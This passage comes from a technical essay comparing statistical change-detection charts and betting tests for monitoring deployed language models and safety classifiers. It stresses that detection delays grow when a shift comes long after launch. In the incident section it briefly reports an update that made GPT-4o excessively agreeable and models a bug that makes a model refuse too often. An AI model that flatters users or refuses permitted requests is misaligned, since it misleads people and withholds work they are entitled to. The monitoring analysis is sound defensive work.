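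Rakitzis and colleagues, who advocate synthetic charts, reasonably objected in 2019 that Knoth's 2016 critique examined only the original design. Knoth calls this "partially correct" and responded by testing four designs, each with and without a head start. The best of the four signals only if two outlying observations and every observation between them are on the same side of normal, but it spends more than 90% of normal operation in its least sensitive state.

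Knoth let the synthetic charts use a different H for each shift size, which no operator could do in practice. A single EWMA with λ = 0.25 still had shorter steady-state delays at every shift size. Adding a single-day limit to the synthetic chart helps with shifts above three standard deviations, but it helps the EWMA just as much. The synthetic chart with a head start keeps an advantage for shifts of at least two standard deviations within the first three observations. That might suit someone who expects a release to fail immediately and badly, though a CUSUM with a declared head start serves the same purpose.

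### The mixed EWMA-CUSUM chart

The compound chart from the previous section, which feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM, has a smaller advantage at the start and loses it sooner. Knoth and colleagues compared several versions with ordinary CUSUM charts, all with an in-control ARL of 170. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the compound chart was slightly faster for change times up to about 5. After that it was no better than the CUSUM. For a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the CUSUM was faster at every change time.

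The original comparison by Abbas and colleagues in 2013 had looked much more favourable to the mixed charts. All their mixed charts had a reference value of 0.5 times the standard deviation of the EWMA, and they compared them with a CUSUM with k = 0.5. Because the EWMA varies much less than the raw data, the mixed charts' reference value is much lower than the CUSUM's. With a smoothing constant of 0.25, it corresponds to k = 0.189.

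The mixed chart was compared with a CUSUM that used k = 0.5, which is too high for detecting a shift of half a standard deviation. With the in-control ARL held at 170, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of about 27 observations for k = 0.5 and about 23 for k = 0.189.

### What makes a fair competitor?

Comparing a chart with an unsuitable one can give misleading results, whether the shift comes early or late. The usual mistake is to assume that two charts are comparable because they have the same value of λ or k.

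The double EWMA chart smooths the data once and then smooths the result again with the same λ. With λ = 0.1, today's observation has a weight of 1%, and observations from eight and nine days ago have the largest weights, at 3.9% each, so its memory is longer than that of an ordinary EWMA with the same λ. In a zero-state test with an in-control ARL of 200, the double chart takes about 57 observations to detect a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. An ordinary EWMA with λ = 0.05, whose statistic has roughly the same long-run variance, also takes 57. Researchers took the double chart to be an improvement over the ordinary chart with λ = 0.1, which takes 69.

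Once the charts match in this way, the odd weighting makes the double chart slower to detect a late shift. For a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations, Knoth and colleagues give zero-state delays of 4.7 observations for the double chart and 4.8 for the ordinary one with λ = 0.05. In steady state the delays are 10.3 and 8.4, and a triple EWMA takes 12.6. *Comparisons of steady-state optimal EWMA and DEWMA charts* (2024) instead chose each chart's settings to minimise its steady-state delay for a given shift. It also found the ordinary EWMA better overall, partly because the double chart did poorly for shifts other than the one it was designed for.

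Another example is the GWMA chart, which has an extra parameter to control how the weights decline. Knoth and colleagues took published zero-state results for it and added an EWMA whose statistic has the same long-run variance. All three charts below have an in-control ARL of about 500, and delays are given in days for the running example.

| Chart | Rise to 2.22% | Rise to 2.44% | Rise to 2.89% |
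|---|---|---|---|
| GWMA | 40.8 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| EWMA with λ = 0.25, the original competitor | 47.5 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| EWMA with λ = 0.152, matched on variance | 34.6 | 8.9 | 2.8 |

The GWMA chart detects the smallest rise faster than the chart it was originally compared with, which was the published argument for using it. The matched EWMA is faster than both in every column. In steady state, the GWMA chart is slightly faster than the matched EWMA for shifts above two standard deviations, because it gives more weight to the latest observation. A single-day limit would also detect these large shifts quickly, with less effort.

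Riaz and colleagues reject this kind of matching. They argue that HWMA and EWMA charts should have the same λ because both then give weight λ to the current observation and 1 − λ to the past. But the length of a chart's memory depends on how it distributes the remaining weight, and this affects how it detects small shifts at least as much as the weight on the current observation does. Two charts with λ = 0.1 can have memories of very different lengths, as the double EWMA shows.

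Riaz and colleagues' other complaint about the choice of competitors is more persuasive. They say the critics compared the HWMA chart with λ = 0.1 to an EWMA chart with λ = 0.05 for small shifts and one with λ = 0.1 for moderate shifts, and suggested a Shewhart chart as the proper competitor for large ones. An operator has to pick a chart before knowing the size of the shift, so it is unfair to compare the HWMA chart to a different competitor for each size. The comparison with the GWMA chart avoids this problem, since a single EWMA chart outperforms it in all three columns.

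Malela-Majika and colleagues reprint a table in which the HWMA chart beats the CUSUM at every shift size. For a shift of one standard deviation, the HWMA with λ = 0.05 takes an average of 8.0 observations to signal, and the CUSUM takes 15.8. That CUSUM has k = 0.125, which suits a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. With k = 0.5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation, and an in-control ARL of about 500, a CUSUM would take about 10.5. The HWMA is still ahead in a zero-state test, but by about 2.5 observations instead of 7.8.

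At least one new chart does well in a fair comparison. In 2023 Abbas proposed a "step CUSUM" intended to work for a wide range of shift sizes. Knoth (2023), in *New CUSUM Charts, the GLR Procedure and the Parabolic Mask*, reports that it performs "quite well" but prefers the older generalised likelihood ratio procedure, which estimates the size of the shift from the data and performs even better. Both are harder to analyse than an ordinary CUSUM.

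### How much the CUSUM and EWMA rankings change

Testing the two standard charts with a late shift instead of one at the start changes the results little, as long as the EWMA has fixed limits. In Lucas and Saccucci's comparison, the EWMA detected a one-standard-deviation shift sooner when it came at the start, and the CUSUM did when it came late, but the difference was at most 0.3 observations in either test.

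Control limits that widen over time make a zero-state test more misleading, because they speed up the detection of early shifts but not late ones. Knoth and colleagues compared the double chart with an EWMA (λ = 0.05) that has such limits. The EWMA's delay in detecting a shift of 1.1 standard deviations rises from 4.8 observations at the start to 8.4 in steady state, so a critic who used only a zero-state test could be misled about this chart too.

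The two tests give the most different results on how much memory a chart should have. With an in-control ARL of 200, Knoth and colleagues found that reducing λ from 0.05 to 0.007 cut the zero-state delay for a one-standard-deviation shift from 5.7 observations to 3.8. With λ at 0.007, the chart takes 99 days to halve the weight of an observation. They also cite a 2004 result by Wong and colleagues on charts that average a fixed number of recent observations. If such charts have the same in-control ARL, the one with the longest window is always the fastest in a zero-state test, whatever the size of the shift, so choosing a window by that test would mean lengthening it without end.

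Testing with a late shift gives usable values for the window length and the EWMA's λ. With an in-control ARL of 370 and a shift after about 100 quiet observations, the best window for detecting a shift of one standard deviation is 9 observations, and the best λ is 0.14. For a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, the best window is 20 observations and the best λ is 0.07.

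## Do studies of deployed models test for late shifts?

If deployed models mostly change long after launch, a chart's detection speed on day 400 matters more than its speed on day 1. The available records show many late changes, but they are poorly suited to catching faults at launch. Some studies of monitors for language models place the shift after several hundred observations, one places it after a handful, and one simulation starts every chart at the moment of the change.

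### How often models change

Over more than four months, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found 37 suspected changes in 29 of 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider). Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the possible first tokens of the reply, which can change after a single step of further training. Observation averaged 83 days per endpoint and totaled 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

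If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would run for about 14 months on average before its first change, and about 5% of endpoints would change in their first three weeks. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. In June and July 2025, the researchers wrote to several providers about changes they suspected had already happened. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

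The study could not have found a fault present at launch, because a fault in every sample creates no difference for its rule to detect. The rule compares the latest 24 hourly samples with the previous 24, and flags a change when the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It needs about six days of data to work fully. A slow drift would also be hard to detect, because adjacent days would look alike. Some of the flagged changes may not matter to users. One was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

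In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) used prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model alters which one is more likely. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted a change only if at least four days of the old behaviour came before at least four days of the new. Eight endpoints met this standard, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The researchers had favoured cheap endpoints, which may be less stable. One of the eight changes occurred at the provider Together AI, which, according to its public changelog, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion on 29 January 2026.

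In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, detected a change in a model served by Parasail. The company confirmed the change and said it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Such a failure can happen at any time after a model is deployed.

OpenAI returns a code called system_fingerprint with its responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names over two months. None of the names, including those with a fixed date, was stable enough to identify a single configuration. Many of these configuration changes probably have little effect on what users see, since log-probability tracking found no changes at OpenAI, although it covered a different period.

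### Faults that came to light after launch

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had made its coding tool, Claude Code, worse.

| Change | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
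| System prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first it had trouble telling them apart from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It took the company more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the deletion bug.

Opus 4.6 had been available in Claude Code since February, so all three changes were late shifts for it. But one of them, the instruction to write less, shipped on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. In one later evaluation, the instruction lowered both models' scores by 3%. On separate charts for each model, it would have been a late shift for Opus 4.6 and a day 1 shift for Opus 4.7.

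According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug began degrading a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's responses on 5 August 2025, and its impact increased from 29 August. Anthropic opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the bug appeared and more than three months after the model's release. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the bug's effects initially looked like normal variation. Chauvin and colleagues report that the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak.

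A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from the overall rate. Suppose a similar bug made the model refuse too often. If it affected 16% of requests, a refusal rate of 4.75% among them would bring the overall rate to 2.44%. If it affected only 1%, their refusal rate would have to be 46% to have the same effect. On a chart of the overall rate, the shift may therefore begin weeks after the bug does.

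Other faults last only a few days. In April 2025, nearly a year after GPT-4o's release, an update made the model excessively agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days, as Ristea and Mavroudis recount. If the refusal rate rose to 2.44% for only four days, the daily CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would have only about a one in ten chance of signaling within those four days.

Public incident reports are a biased sample, because a company that catches a fault before release has little reason to publish one. They show that late shifts happen and can go unnoticed for weeks, but not what share of faults comes late.

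### A shift at step 500

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested monitors on models that score prompts for harmfulness. In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. Leong ran every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

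The monitor was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov window test, which compares the latest scores with a fixed reference sample. For every possible score, it calculates the share of recent scores and the share of reference scores at or below that value. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. For example, if 90% of the reference scores and 60% of the latest 100 scores are at or below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.3. The test can detect any change in the distribution of scores, including one that leaves the average the same.

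The reference sample was the first 100 or 200 scores of each stream, depending on the window size. Leong suppressed alarms until the stream was twice that long. Such a monitor cannot detect a fault present from launch.

Leong counted a detection as valid if the alarm came at or after step 500 and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The monitor met this standard in 694 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100, the mean delay in these runs was 39.7 steps. The delay varied with the classifier and the kind of shift, from 23.5 steps for one classifier on known jailbreak prompts to 93.9 steps for another on prompts in Singlish.

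These delays would probably be about the same if the shift came at step 5,000, although Leong did not test this. By step 500 the window is full of harmless scores, and more harmless scores only replace the old ones. If every shifted prompt scores much higher than the harmless ones, each adds 0.01 to the gap in a window of 100. A threshold near 0.3 then takes about 30 steps to reach, however long the harmless period was.

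The 86.8% would fall if the shift came much later. All 800 shifted streams eventually raised an alarm, but 68 did so before the shift, even though the monitor had been active for only 300 steps with the smaller window and 100 with the larger one. If false alarms continued at the same rate, only about one stream in eight would reach step 5,000 without one. This estimate is rough, and it is too low if the early alarms came mainly from a few streams with unrepresentative reference samples. Even so, the valid share depends strongly on how long the monitor runs before the shift, while the delay should barely depend on it.

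### CUSUM and EWMA started at the change

Leong also simulated a weaker, lasting shift in which a fixed share of the scores came from harmful prompts. The simulation compared the window test with a CUSUM chart (k = 0.5) and an EWMA chart (λ = 0.05). Every detector started at the known onset of the shift, so this was a zero-state test. Leong aimed for a false alarm in 5% of streams without a shift, but the rates on validation streams differed.

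| Detector | False-alarm rate | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window test | 8% | 20% | 365 steps | 1,421 steps |
| CUSUM | 6% | 4% | 931 steps | 88 steps |
| EWMA | 4% | 4% | 917 steps | 97 steps |

At 12% contamination, the window test detected only 55% of the shifted streams. This is plausible, because harmful scores in 12% of the window create a gap of about 0.12, which is too small to trigger detection unless chance variation widens it.

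The table does not establish whether the EWMA or the CUSUM is faster. The EWMA was 14 steps faster at 4% contamination, despite its lower false-alarm rate. The CUSUM was nine steps faster at 12%, but its threshold was looser. If the scores were normally distributed, raising the threshold enough to match the EWMA's false-alarm rate would add three or four steps to the CUSUM's delay. With only 20 shifted streams at each level of contamination, differences this small could be due to chance. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. If they come from 50 streams, as the calibration did, the CUSUM's 6% represents three streams and the EWMA's 4% represents two.

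The results would probably hold if the shift came late. For the CUSUM, the zero-state delay is again an upper bound if the scores are independent, so a later shift at 12% contamination should take at most about 88 steps to detect on average. The EWMA has no such guarantee, but with λ = 0.05 the weight of its value at the onset halves every 13.5 steps. Even an unfavorable value should therefore add at most a few dozen steps, which is little compared with a delay of 917. The window test would start with a window full of harmless scores, but this could not eliminate a gap of more than 1,300 steps.

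Both charts should therefore still outperform the window test at low contamination when the shift starts late, at least for data like Leong's simulated scores. (Leong's runs on more varied harmless traffic give conflicting results for the CUSUM's false alarms.) The known onset has little effect here because the shifts are weak and the delays are much longer than the charts' memories. It could matter much more for a strong shift, which a chart detects within a few observations, or for a chart whose memory keeps growing.

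Another of Leong's tests relied on knowing when each shift began. Its detector compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, and it examined only full windows of 100 steps that started exactly at the onset. It detected all 120 shifts after exactly 100 steps, the earliest it could. This result is a poor guide to the delay in deployment, where an operator does not know when a shift begins and so cannot align the windows with it.

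### Monitors that add up evidence from a baseline

Stability Monitor sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint and treats the replies as a "fingerprint". It compares each new fingerprint with the first one, which serves as the baseline. Each comparison gives a p-value, and the system combines all the p-values since the baseline into one measure of evidence. When this measure passes a threshold, the system reports a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

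Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour. They made each change after only "a few fingerprints". The system detected switches to another model family, a newer version, different serving software and lower-precision weights on the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is.

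That last result might be very different after a long quiet period. One standard method of turning p-values into evidence multiplies the running total by 1/(2√p) for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 cuts it to 71%. While nothing changes, the natural logarithm of the evidence falls by an average of 0.19 per fingerprint. Suppose the system uses this method with an alarm threshold of 100, and the evidence cannot restart between alarms. If a change takes 18 fingerprints to detect after three quiet ones, each fingerprint after the change adds about 0.29 to the logarithm. After 30 quiet days with a fingerprint every four hours, detecting the same change would take about 137 fingerprints, or 23 days instead of three.

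This calculation shows only a possible fault, because Leshin and colleagues do not specify how they convert p-values into evidence or whether old evidence can expire. A system that uses the starting point with the strongest evidence of a change, as a CUSUM does, would avoid the problem. Detection of the four large changes would probably be less affected, since one comparison can supply a lot of evidence. Repeating the temperature test after 10, 100 and 1,000 fingerprints with no change would show whether the problem occurs.

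*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used a longer quiet period before the change, which came at position 300 of 1,200. Li monitored an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers, by having it regularly re-grade a fixed set of answers that humans had already graded. Each condition had 60 runs. A test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every observation, raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on one dataset and 10 of 60 on the other.

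Li's preferred monitor is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that bets on the judge having changed. For an artificial change in the judge's grades, its median delay was 120 positions on the first dataset, compared with 295 for Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the CUSUM chart. The length of the quiet period before the change may have favoured the e-process, which sizes each bet by the average past deviation from normal. If that average covers the whole history, a long quiet period dilutes it, as happens with the running average of refusal rates. By a rough calculation, a change at position 3,000 would then take about 300 positions to detect, and most of the advantage over Page–Hinkley would disappear. Page–Hinkley would also slow somewhat, though, because its threshold would need recalibrating for the longer stream.

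Leong's results may show the same weakness. When a shift came after 500 quiet steps, a betting test that accumulates evidence from the start took 35.7 steps on average to detect it. The window test took 27.5 when it had the same reference data.

### A better test

A better test would repeat the same shift at several change times. For the refusal-rate example, days 1, 30, 100 and 400 would be reasonable. Day 1 represents a faulty release, by day 30 most head starts have worn off, and the two later dates show whether the delay keeps growing. Each chart must keep the same settings for all four, because operators won't know the change time in advance.

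All charts should have the same false-alarm rate. Establishing this takes far more than 50 streams, because with 50, an estimated rate of 5% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The standard deviation of in-control run lengths is about equal to their mean, so 10,000 simulated runs would give the in-control ARL to within about 1%. The analyst should then check the thresholds on fresh data. In Leong's main experiment, one of the calibration streams contained the same 500 prompts as every control stream, so the controls were not an independent check.

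For each change time τ, the analyst should report the conditional expected delay, D(τ), and the share of runs that ended in a false alarm before the shift. For charts with an in-control ARL of 938 days and a constant false-alarm rate, that share should be roughly as follows.

| Rise begins on | Runs with an earlier false alarm |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0% |
| Day 30 | 3% |
| Day 100 | 10% |
| Day 400 | 35% |

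If a chart clearly departs from these figures, its false-alarm rate changes with age, as the HWMA chart's probably does. The analyst can also use the shares to work out how many runs to simulate. For a rise on day 400, getting 10,000 usable runs requires simulating about 15,300.

The shifts should resemble those in the incident reports. The test should include a lasting step, a fault that spreads over several weeks, and a fault that ends after four days. For the short fault, the chance of an alarm before it ends is more informative than the average delay.

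*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Zhou and colleagues define delay only for runs with no alarm before the change and compare monitors at the same nominal in-control ARL. They also used data from the 60 days before and the 60 days after a real update to an AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes, in the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco. Monitors that learned what to look for as data arrived were substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. When a run ended without an alarm, Zhou and colleagues counted its delay only up to the end of the stream. This understates the delay of slow monitors, so the share of such runs should appear next to the average delay.

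An analyst could also use real data of this kind to test several change times, by starting each chart on the day of the update and, in separate runs, 10, 30 and 60 days before it. The baseline would come from still earlier notes. The update and the notes after it would be the same in every run, so any consistent difference in delay would come from the length of the quiet period and the particular notes in it.

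## How should false alarms be counted over a long deployment?

Most of the comparisons so far gave competing charts the same in-control ARL, which allows false alarms but fixes the average time between them. Operators use anytime-valid tests, which stay valid however often the results are checked, to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm small, even if monitoring never ends. This stricter limit delays the detection of late shifts, and the delay can range from a few weeks to more than a year depending on how the test handles old evidence.

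### What a mean of 938 days conceals

The CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 averages 938 days to a false alarm. Once it has settled down, its chance of a false alarm is about the same every day, so its run lengths are roughly exponential:

P(L ≤ m) ≈ 1 − exp(−m/ARL).

The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 32% in the first year, and half of all such charts raise one by day 650. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies the same formula to heart attack patients. With an ARL of 180 measurements, the formula predicts an alarm within 60 measurements for 28% of patients whose potassium level is stable. In fact, 39% of survivors had an alarm within 60 measurements, and the paper concludes that survivors' levels change too.

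*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* argues that the ARL is an exhaustive measure in such cases, because the mean determines the whole distribution. This doesn't hold for every chart. A chart that raises an alarm on day 1 with probability one half, and otherwise runs for 1,875 days on average, also has an ARL of 938 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) warn in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that ARL control alone permits such early false alarms.

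*Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) quotes a 1985 remark by Yashchin that CUSUM users probably feel uneasy about choosing an ARL, and that they typically want a probability of at least, say, 0.99 that no false alarm will occur within a certain time, such as a factory shift. For the refusal-rate chart, the exponential formula converts such a target into an ARL, and Siegmund's approximation then gives the threshold and the delay in detecting a rise to 2.44%.

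| Chance of a false alarm within a year | In-control ARL (days) | Threshold h | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 938 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 3,464 | 6.3 | 12.9 |
| 5% | 7,116 | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| 1% | 36,317 | 8.6 | 17.6 |

Cutting the yearly chance from 32% to 1% costs about a week of delay. (Real refusal counts are skewed, so false alarms would be more frequent than the table implies, especially at the higher thresholds.)

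A limit on false alarms in one year doesn't restrict them in later years. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm before the shift, however late the shift comes. *Asymptotic Optimality in Bayesian Change-Point Detection Problems* points out that this is equivalent to limiting the probability of a false alarm over an infinite run with no shift. No CUSUM chart with a finite ARL can meet this limit, because a finite mean run length makes an eventual false alarm certain. A chart that does meet it has an infinite ARL, because it has some chance of never raising a false alarm. An analyst therefore can't compare a lifetime test and a CUSUM chart fairly by matching their ARLs.

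### Betting against a normal refusal rate

Lifetime tests are easiest to understand as gambling. A gambler starts with $1 and each evening bets 10% of the money that the next day's sample will contain at least 25 refusals. At the normal refusal rate, this happens on about 15.5% of days, so a fair bet returns about 6.45 times the stake. A win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.55 and a loss by 0.9. If the refusal rate is normal, no rule for when to stop playing can raise the expected final amount above $1. If the rate rises to 2.44%, the gambler wins on about 48% of days and the money typically grows by about 17% a day.

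The gambler's money is an e-process: a running measure of evidence, never negative, whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 while nothing has changed. Writing M for its value, Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, states that

P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching $20. If the chance of ever getting there were above 5%, the expected final amount would be more than the $1 starting stake, which is impossible in a fair game. An operator who raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses such tests to decide when a prediction model needs retraining, and gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits the chance to 1%.

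The bet on 25 or more refusals is simple but weak. The best bet for detecting a rise to 2.44% multiplies the gambler's money each day by the likelihood ratio, exp(X − 0.5), where X is again how many standard deviations the day's refusal rate is above normal. The logarithm of that ratio is the CUSUM chart's daily score, so the logarithm of this e-process is a CUSUM without resets. In the 13-day example, the gambler's dollar shrinks to 33 cents by day 4, grows to $16.60 by day 12 and reaches $96 on day 13, when the CUSUM chart also signals.

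With real counts, the operator should use the exact binomial likelihood ratio. The normal approximation raises the expected multiplier on a day without drift from 1 to about 1.04. Ville's inequality then no longer applies, because it requires an expected multiplier of at most 1.

### Monitoring a model's risk by betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, apply this idea to deployed models. Each observation has a loss z between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The operator chooses a limit ε for the expected loss and bets that the limit is being broken:

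M = product of (1 + λ(z − ε)) over all observations so far.

The bet λ may change with each observation, but it must be at least 0 and below 1/ε, and it may depend only on earlier data. The alarm comes when M reaches 1/δ, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ.

If a refusal counts as a loss of 1 and ε is 2%, a bet of λ = 0.224 multiplies M by 1.22 for each refusal and by 0.9955 for any other response. These factors are the likelihood ratios of the Bernoulli CUSUM. The guarantee holds as long as the expected loss of each response, given everything before it, is no higher than ε, even if the responses aren't independent.

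Timans and colleagues tested the betting monitor on detectors of unfamiliar images, a classifier of satellite photographs and a model of a ship's gas turbine. They monitored many settings of each system side by side, with ε and δ both at 0.1, and ran 50 trials. The betting monitor raised no false alarms for any setting in any test, although the guarantee allowed up to 10%. A simpler monitor compared the average loss over the last 50 observations with the limit. In the image test with gradually more unfamiliar images, the simpler monitor took 77 steps, against 349 for the betting monitor with the same window, but its false-alarm rate exceeded 10% for 71% of settings.

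### The cost of a single test begun at launch

The gambler's expected money stays at $1 in normal operation only because a few very lucky runs offset the losses in most others. With the matched bet, the logarithm of the money has the same problem as any CUSUM without resets. It falls by an average of 0.5 a day in normal operation and climbs by an average of only 0.5 a day after the rise.

The test raises an alarm when its statistic reaches 20, which means its logarithm must reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0. If the rise is present at launch, the expected path of the logarithm reaches 3.0 in about 6 days. A year without the rise lowers the expected logarithm by 182.5, so a rise that begins after that year takes about 371 days to detect. A zero-state test would show only the 6-day delay, because it assumes the rise is present at launch.

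A bet of size c multiplies the money by exp(cX − c²/2), so c = 1 is the matched bet. Smaller bets lose less before the rise but win less after it. The last three columns give the number of days until the expected path reaches 20.

| Bet size c | Lost per quiet day (log) | Gained per day after the rise (log) | Rise at launch | After 365 quiet days | After 1,000 quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
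| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 371 | 1,006 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 8 | 130 | 341 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.219 | 14 | 66 | 157 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 32 | 51 | 84 |

For any fixed bet, the delay grows in proportion to the quiet period. Timans and colleagues find the same in their worst-case delay analysis, where the change time appears as a separate term alongside log(1/δ). Their derivation replaces log(1 + x) with x, which is accurate for small bets but too optimistic for the matched bet. When the refusal rate is exactly at the limit, this approximation gives the matched bet no loss, but the true loss is 0.43 a day.

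A safety margin makes the problem worse. If the operator sets the limit at 2.2% because a normal rate of 2% might vary slightly, the best fixed bet against 2.44% loses 0.34 a day before the rise and gains only 0.13 a day after it. Each day before the rise then adds about 2.6 days to the detection delay.

### Bets that adapt

A gambler who sits out the quiet days loses nothing on them. Timans and colleagues use the rule

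λ = (m − ε)/(v + (m − ε)²),

where m and v are the running mean and variance of past losses. They set the bet to zero when m is below ε and never let it exceed 1/(2ε).

In the refusal example with a limit of exactly 2%, the running mean is above the limit about half the time by chance, but only slightly, so the bets are tiny. By a rough calculation, a year of such bets loses about 1.5 on the log scale instead of 182.5. But the quiet year also holds down the running mean after the rise, as it did in the running-average chart, and this keeps the bets small when they should be large. The alarm comes about 60 days after the rise, or about 22 days if the mean covers only the last 30 days.

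How much history the gambler averages matters even more with a safety margin. If the limit is 2.2% and the gambler averages the whole history, they would not expect to place a substantial bet until about 300 days after the rise, because the mean takes that long to pass 2.2%. A 30-day mean would pass it in about 14 days.

The experiments fit this explanation. On the turbine data, where the equipment wears out slowly, the betting monitor took an average of 1,416 steps to detect a violation with the full history and 394 with a window of 50. In a test where unfamiliar images replaced all the normal ones early on, the window made almost no difference (91 steps against 90). That shift was also much stronger, so the tests differ in more than timing. Still, a developer who tried only the early shift would have seen no reason to use a window. The window doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as it affects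 only the size of the bets, not the accumulated money.

Vovk and colleagues use a different adaptive bet, the "Simple Jumper". It splits the money equally between three accounts: one for bets on unusually low values, one for bets on unusually high values, and one that is never bet. At each step, it redistributes 1% of the total equally among the three. The account that is never bet starts with a third of the money and loses at most two thirds of a percent of its balance per step, so over a year of daily observations the natural log of the total can fall by at most about 3.5.

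Vovk and colleagues compared a single test with a CUSUM version on a stream of 1,000 white wines followed by red ones. With one prediction model, the single test with a threshold of 100 and the CUSUM version with a threshold of 10,000 both had a median delay of 55 wines. For the two to signal together, the single test must have lost about 99% of its betting capital before the red wines arrived. That loss did little harm after 1,000 observations, but it would keep growing if the change came later. They consider a single test suitable for the first stages of monitoring and less so later.

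A monitor that averages all the data since launch can be slow to detect drift, even if it doesn't use a betting method. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the glide software package, simulates weekly checks of an AI assistant's hallucination rate. Its anytime-valid monitor computes a confidence bound for the average rate over all weeks so far and signals when the bound passes 30%. In 50 weeks with the true rate steady at 28%, the monitor raised no false alarms, while computing a new confidence interval each week raised four. In a second simulation, the true rate rose past 30% in week 18, but the monitor didn't signal until week 38. By then the true rate was about 55%, while the average since launch was about 36%.

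### Restarting the evidence every day

The remedy is to begin a new bet at every possible change time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, start a fresh e-process each day and combine them all into one number. They do this in two ways. The Shiryaev–Roberts form adds up the e-processes, using the recursion already given for that procedure. The CUSUM form keeps only the largest:

C = max(C, 1) × Λ, starting at C = 0,

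where Λ is the day's multiplier. With Λ = exp(X − 0.5), C is the exponential of a CUSUM that resets a day later. But Λ doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio. Any fair or unfavourable bet will do, which lets an operator monitor quantities whose distribution is unknown.

Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the score differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the team lost by at least one point on average before the change and that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. Their detector, with an in-control ARL of at least 1,000 games, signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

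The guarantee has a short proof. Imagine that the gambler brings a new dollar every day and bets it separately. Since all the bets are fair, the expected total on stopping is at most the expected number of dollars brought, which is the expected number of days played. If the gambler stops when the total reaches A, that number must be at least A. So

in-control ARL ≥ A.

Now suppose the gambler also stops after m days if the total hasn't reached A. The expected total is then at most m. An alarm by day m would make it at least A, so

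P(false alarm within m observations) ≤ m/A.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) states both guarantees for detectors that require no knowledge of the old or new distribution. The second guarantee rules out the chart based on a coin toss on day 1. With A = 938, the chance of a false alarm is at most 3.2% in the first 30 days and 39% in the first year.

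The threshold A is often higher than necessary. In the CUSUM form with A = 938, the refusal-rate chart would have a true in-control ARL of about 6,000 days by Siegmund's formula, and a rise to 2.44% would take 14 days to detect instead of 10.3. The Shiryaev–Roberts form is less conservative, with a true ARL of roughly 1,700 days. Shin and colleagues recommend it when the threshold has to come from the guarantee, because the sum can never be smaller than its largest term. On day 13 of the example, the sum is 987, above the threshold of 938, while the CUSUM form is at 288.

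### A lifetime limit with restarts

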